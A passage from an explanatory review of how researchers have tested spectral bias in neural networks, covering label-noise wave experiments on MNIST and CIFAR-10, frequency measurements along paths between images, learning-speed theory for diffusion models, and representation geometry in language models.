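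For kernel regression, the theory predicts the test error, including the constants, for each number of training examples. This is a quantitative test, but it measures learning in examples rather than training steps. Karkada and colleagues report that fully connected networks whose features changed during training learned the polynomials of CIFAR images in the predicted order.

### Adding waves to the labels

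Another approach is to add a wave of known frequency to the labels and see when the network learns it. Rahaman and colleagues added $\beta\sin(k\|\mathbf x\|)$ to the labels of two MNIST classes, where $\|\mathbf x\|$ is the length of the image vector, and tracked the error on separate images with clean labels. A low-frequency wave raised even the lowest error reached during training. With a high-frequency wave, the error first fell and then rose as the network fitted the wave, and increasing $\beta$ hardly raised the lowest error.

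These curves test the order of learning, but they are hard to compare with a predicted speed, partly because the frequency has no natural scale. For example, one of the high frequencies was $k=0.5$, but by the printed formula that wave completes at most 2.2 cycles over all possible images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no image vector is longer than 28. Xu and colleagues also object that the added noise contaminates the labels.

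Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the method to classifiers with ten classes. They move a share $S(\mathbf x)$ of each label's probability from the correct class to all classes equally, where

$$S(\mathbf x)=\alpha\left(1+\sin\big(2\pi f(\|\mathbf x\|-\text{average length})\big)\right).$$

The validation loss on clean labels minus the loss on the altered labels measures how well the network has learned the wave. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks fitted waves of low enough frequency almost at once, but did not fit waves of high enough frequency within 250 epochs. A residual network fitted the wave at $f=0.04$ at around epoch 150. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more easily. The method gives rough learning times for single frequencies, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used it to compare networks, not to test a formula.

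Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also made the wave vary along a single direction in image space, choosing directions that are themselves waves across the picture. The experiment therefore has two frequencies, the response frequency $f$ and the image frequency that sets the direction. At a fixed $f$, networks learned the wave most readily along directions of low but nonzero image frequency. They suggest that this may be because natural images supply denser data along these directions, because high image frequencies have small amplitudes, or because convolution favours low image frequencies.

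### Paths between images

To avoid altering the labels, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also measured frequencies along straight lines between pairs of test images. They blended one image into the other in 50 to 100 steps, recorded the class probabilities at each step and took the discrete Fourier transform of those probabilities. Their measure is the share of the spectrum above a fixed frequency. It rose as expected when they tested it on functions of known frequency.

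On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share rose during training for paths between classes and fell for paths within a class. More accurate networks had a larger gap between the two. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share between classes also rose. Within classes, it fell for some architectures and rose for others, and it was higher in classes with more varied images.

A trained classifier therefore doesn't simply move from low to high frequencies everywhere. The method doesn't test the order of learning in the usual sense, because there is no target spectrum to compare with, and it doesn't test the speed of learning. Part of the gap would also appear for a classifier that changed smoothly from one class to the other, because its outputs differ at the two ends of the path and the discrete transform adds the edge effect described earlier. The blended images also don't look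 like natural photographs.

Rahaman and colleagues instead searched for curved paths between CIFAR-10 images that a 20-layer residual network assigned to the same class, including images altered to fool it. For every pair they tried, they found a path along which the predicted class never changed. These paths were on average only 3% longer than the straight line. This is consistent with a function that has few isolated regions, but they studied a trained network, so the result doesn't show the order or speed in which networks learn frequencies.

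### Image generators and language models

The clearest test of learning speed on images uses the data's principal components instead of response frequencies. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For a linear denoiser at noise level $\sigma$, the weights for a principal component with variance $\lambda$ approach their final values as $e^{-2\eta t(\sigma^2+\lambda)}$. By combining all noise levels, they calculate how the variance of the generated images grows along each component. The time for this variance to get halfway to its correct value on a logarithmic scale, for example, is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a component with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In natural images, the components with the most variance are coarse shapes, so the model learns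 those before fine detail.

In experiments on natural images, this law also held for a deep fully connected network. In convolutional networks, many components appeared almost at the same time, which Wang and Pehlevan attribute to each unit receiving input from only a small patch of the image. The law gives relative times that experiments can clearly contradict, so this is a stronger test than most measurements on classifiers. But like the $N^3$ result for image phases, it isn't evidence for or against the $k^2$ law for response frequency.

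Spectral measurements on language models describe how the activations are distributed at a given moment. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows two numbers through the training of the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. One estimates how many dimensions the model's internal representations effectively use, and the other how quickly their variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. Both go through similar phases whichever texts are used to measure them. Accuracy on a set of science questions was higher when the representations were more compact. Neither number measures how fast the output varies with the input, so they don't test the order or speed at which a language model learns different response frequencies.
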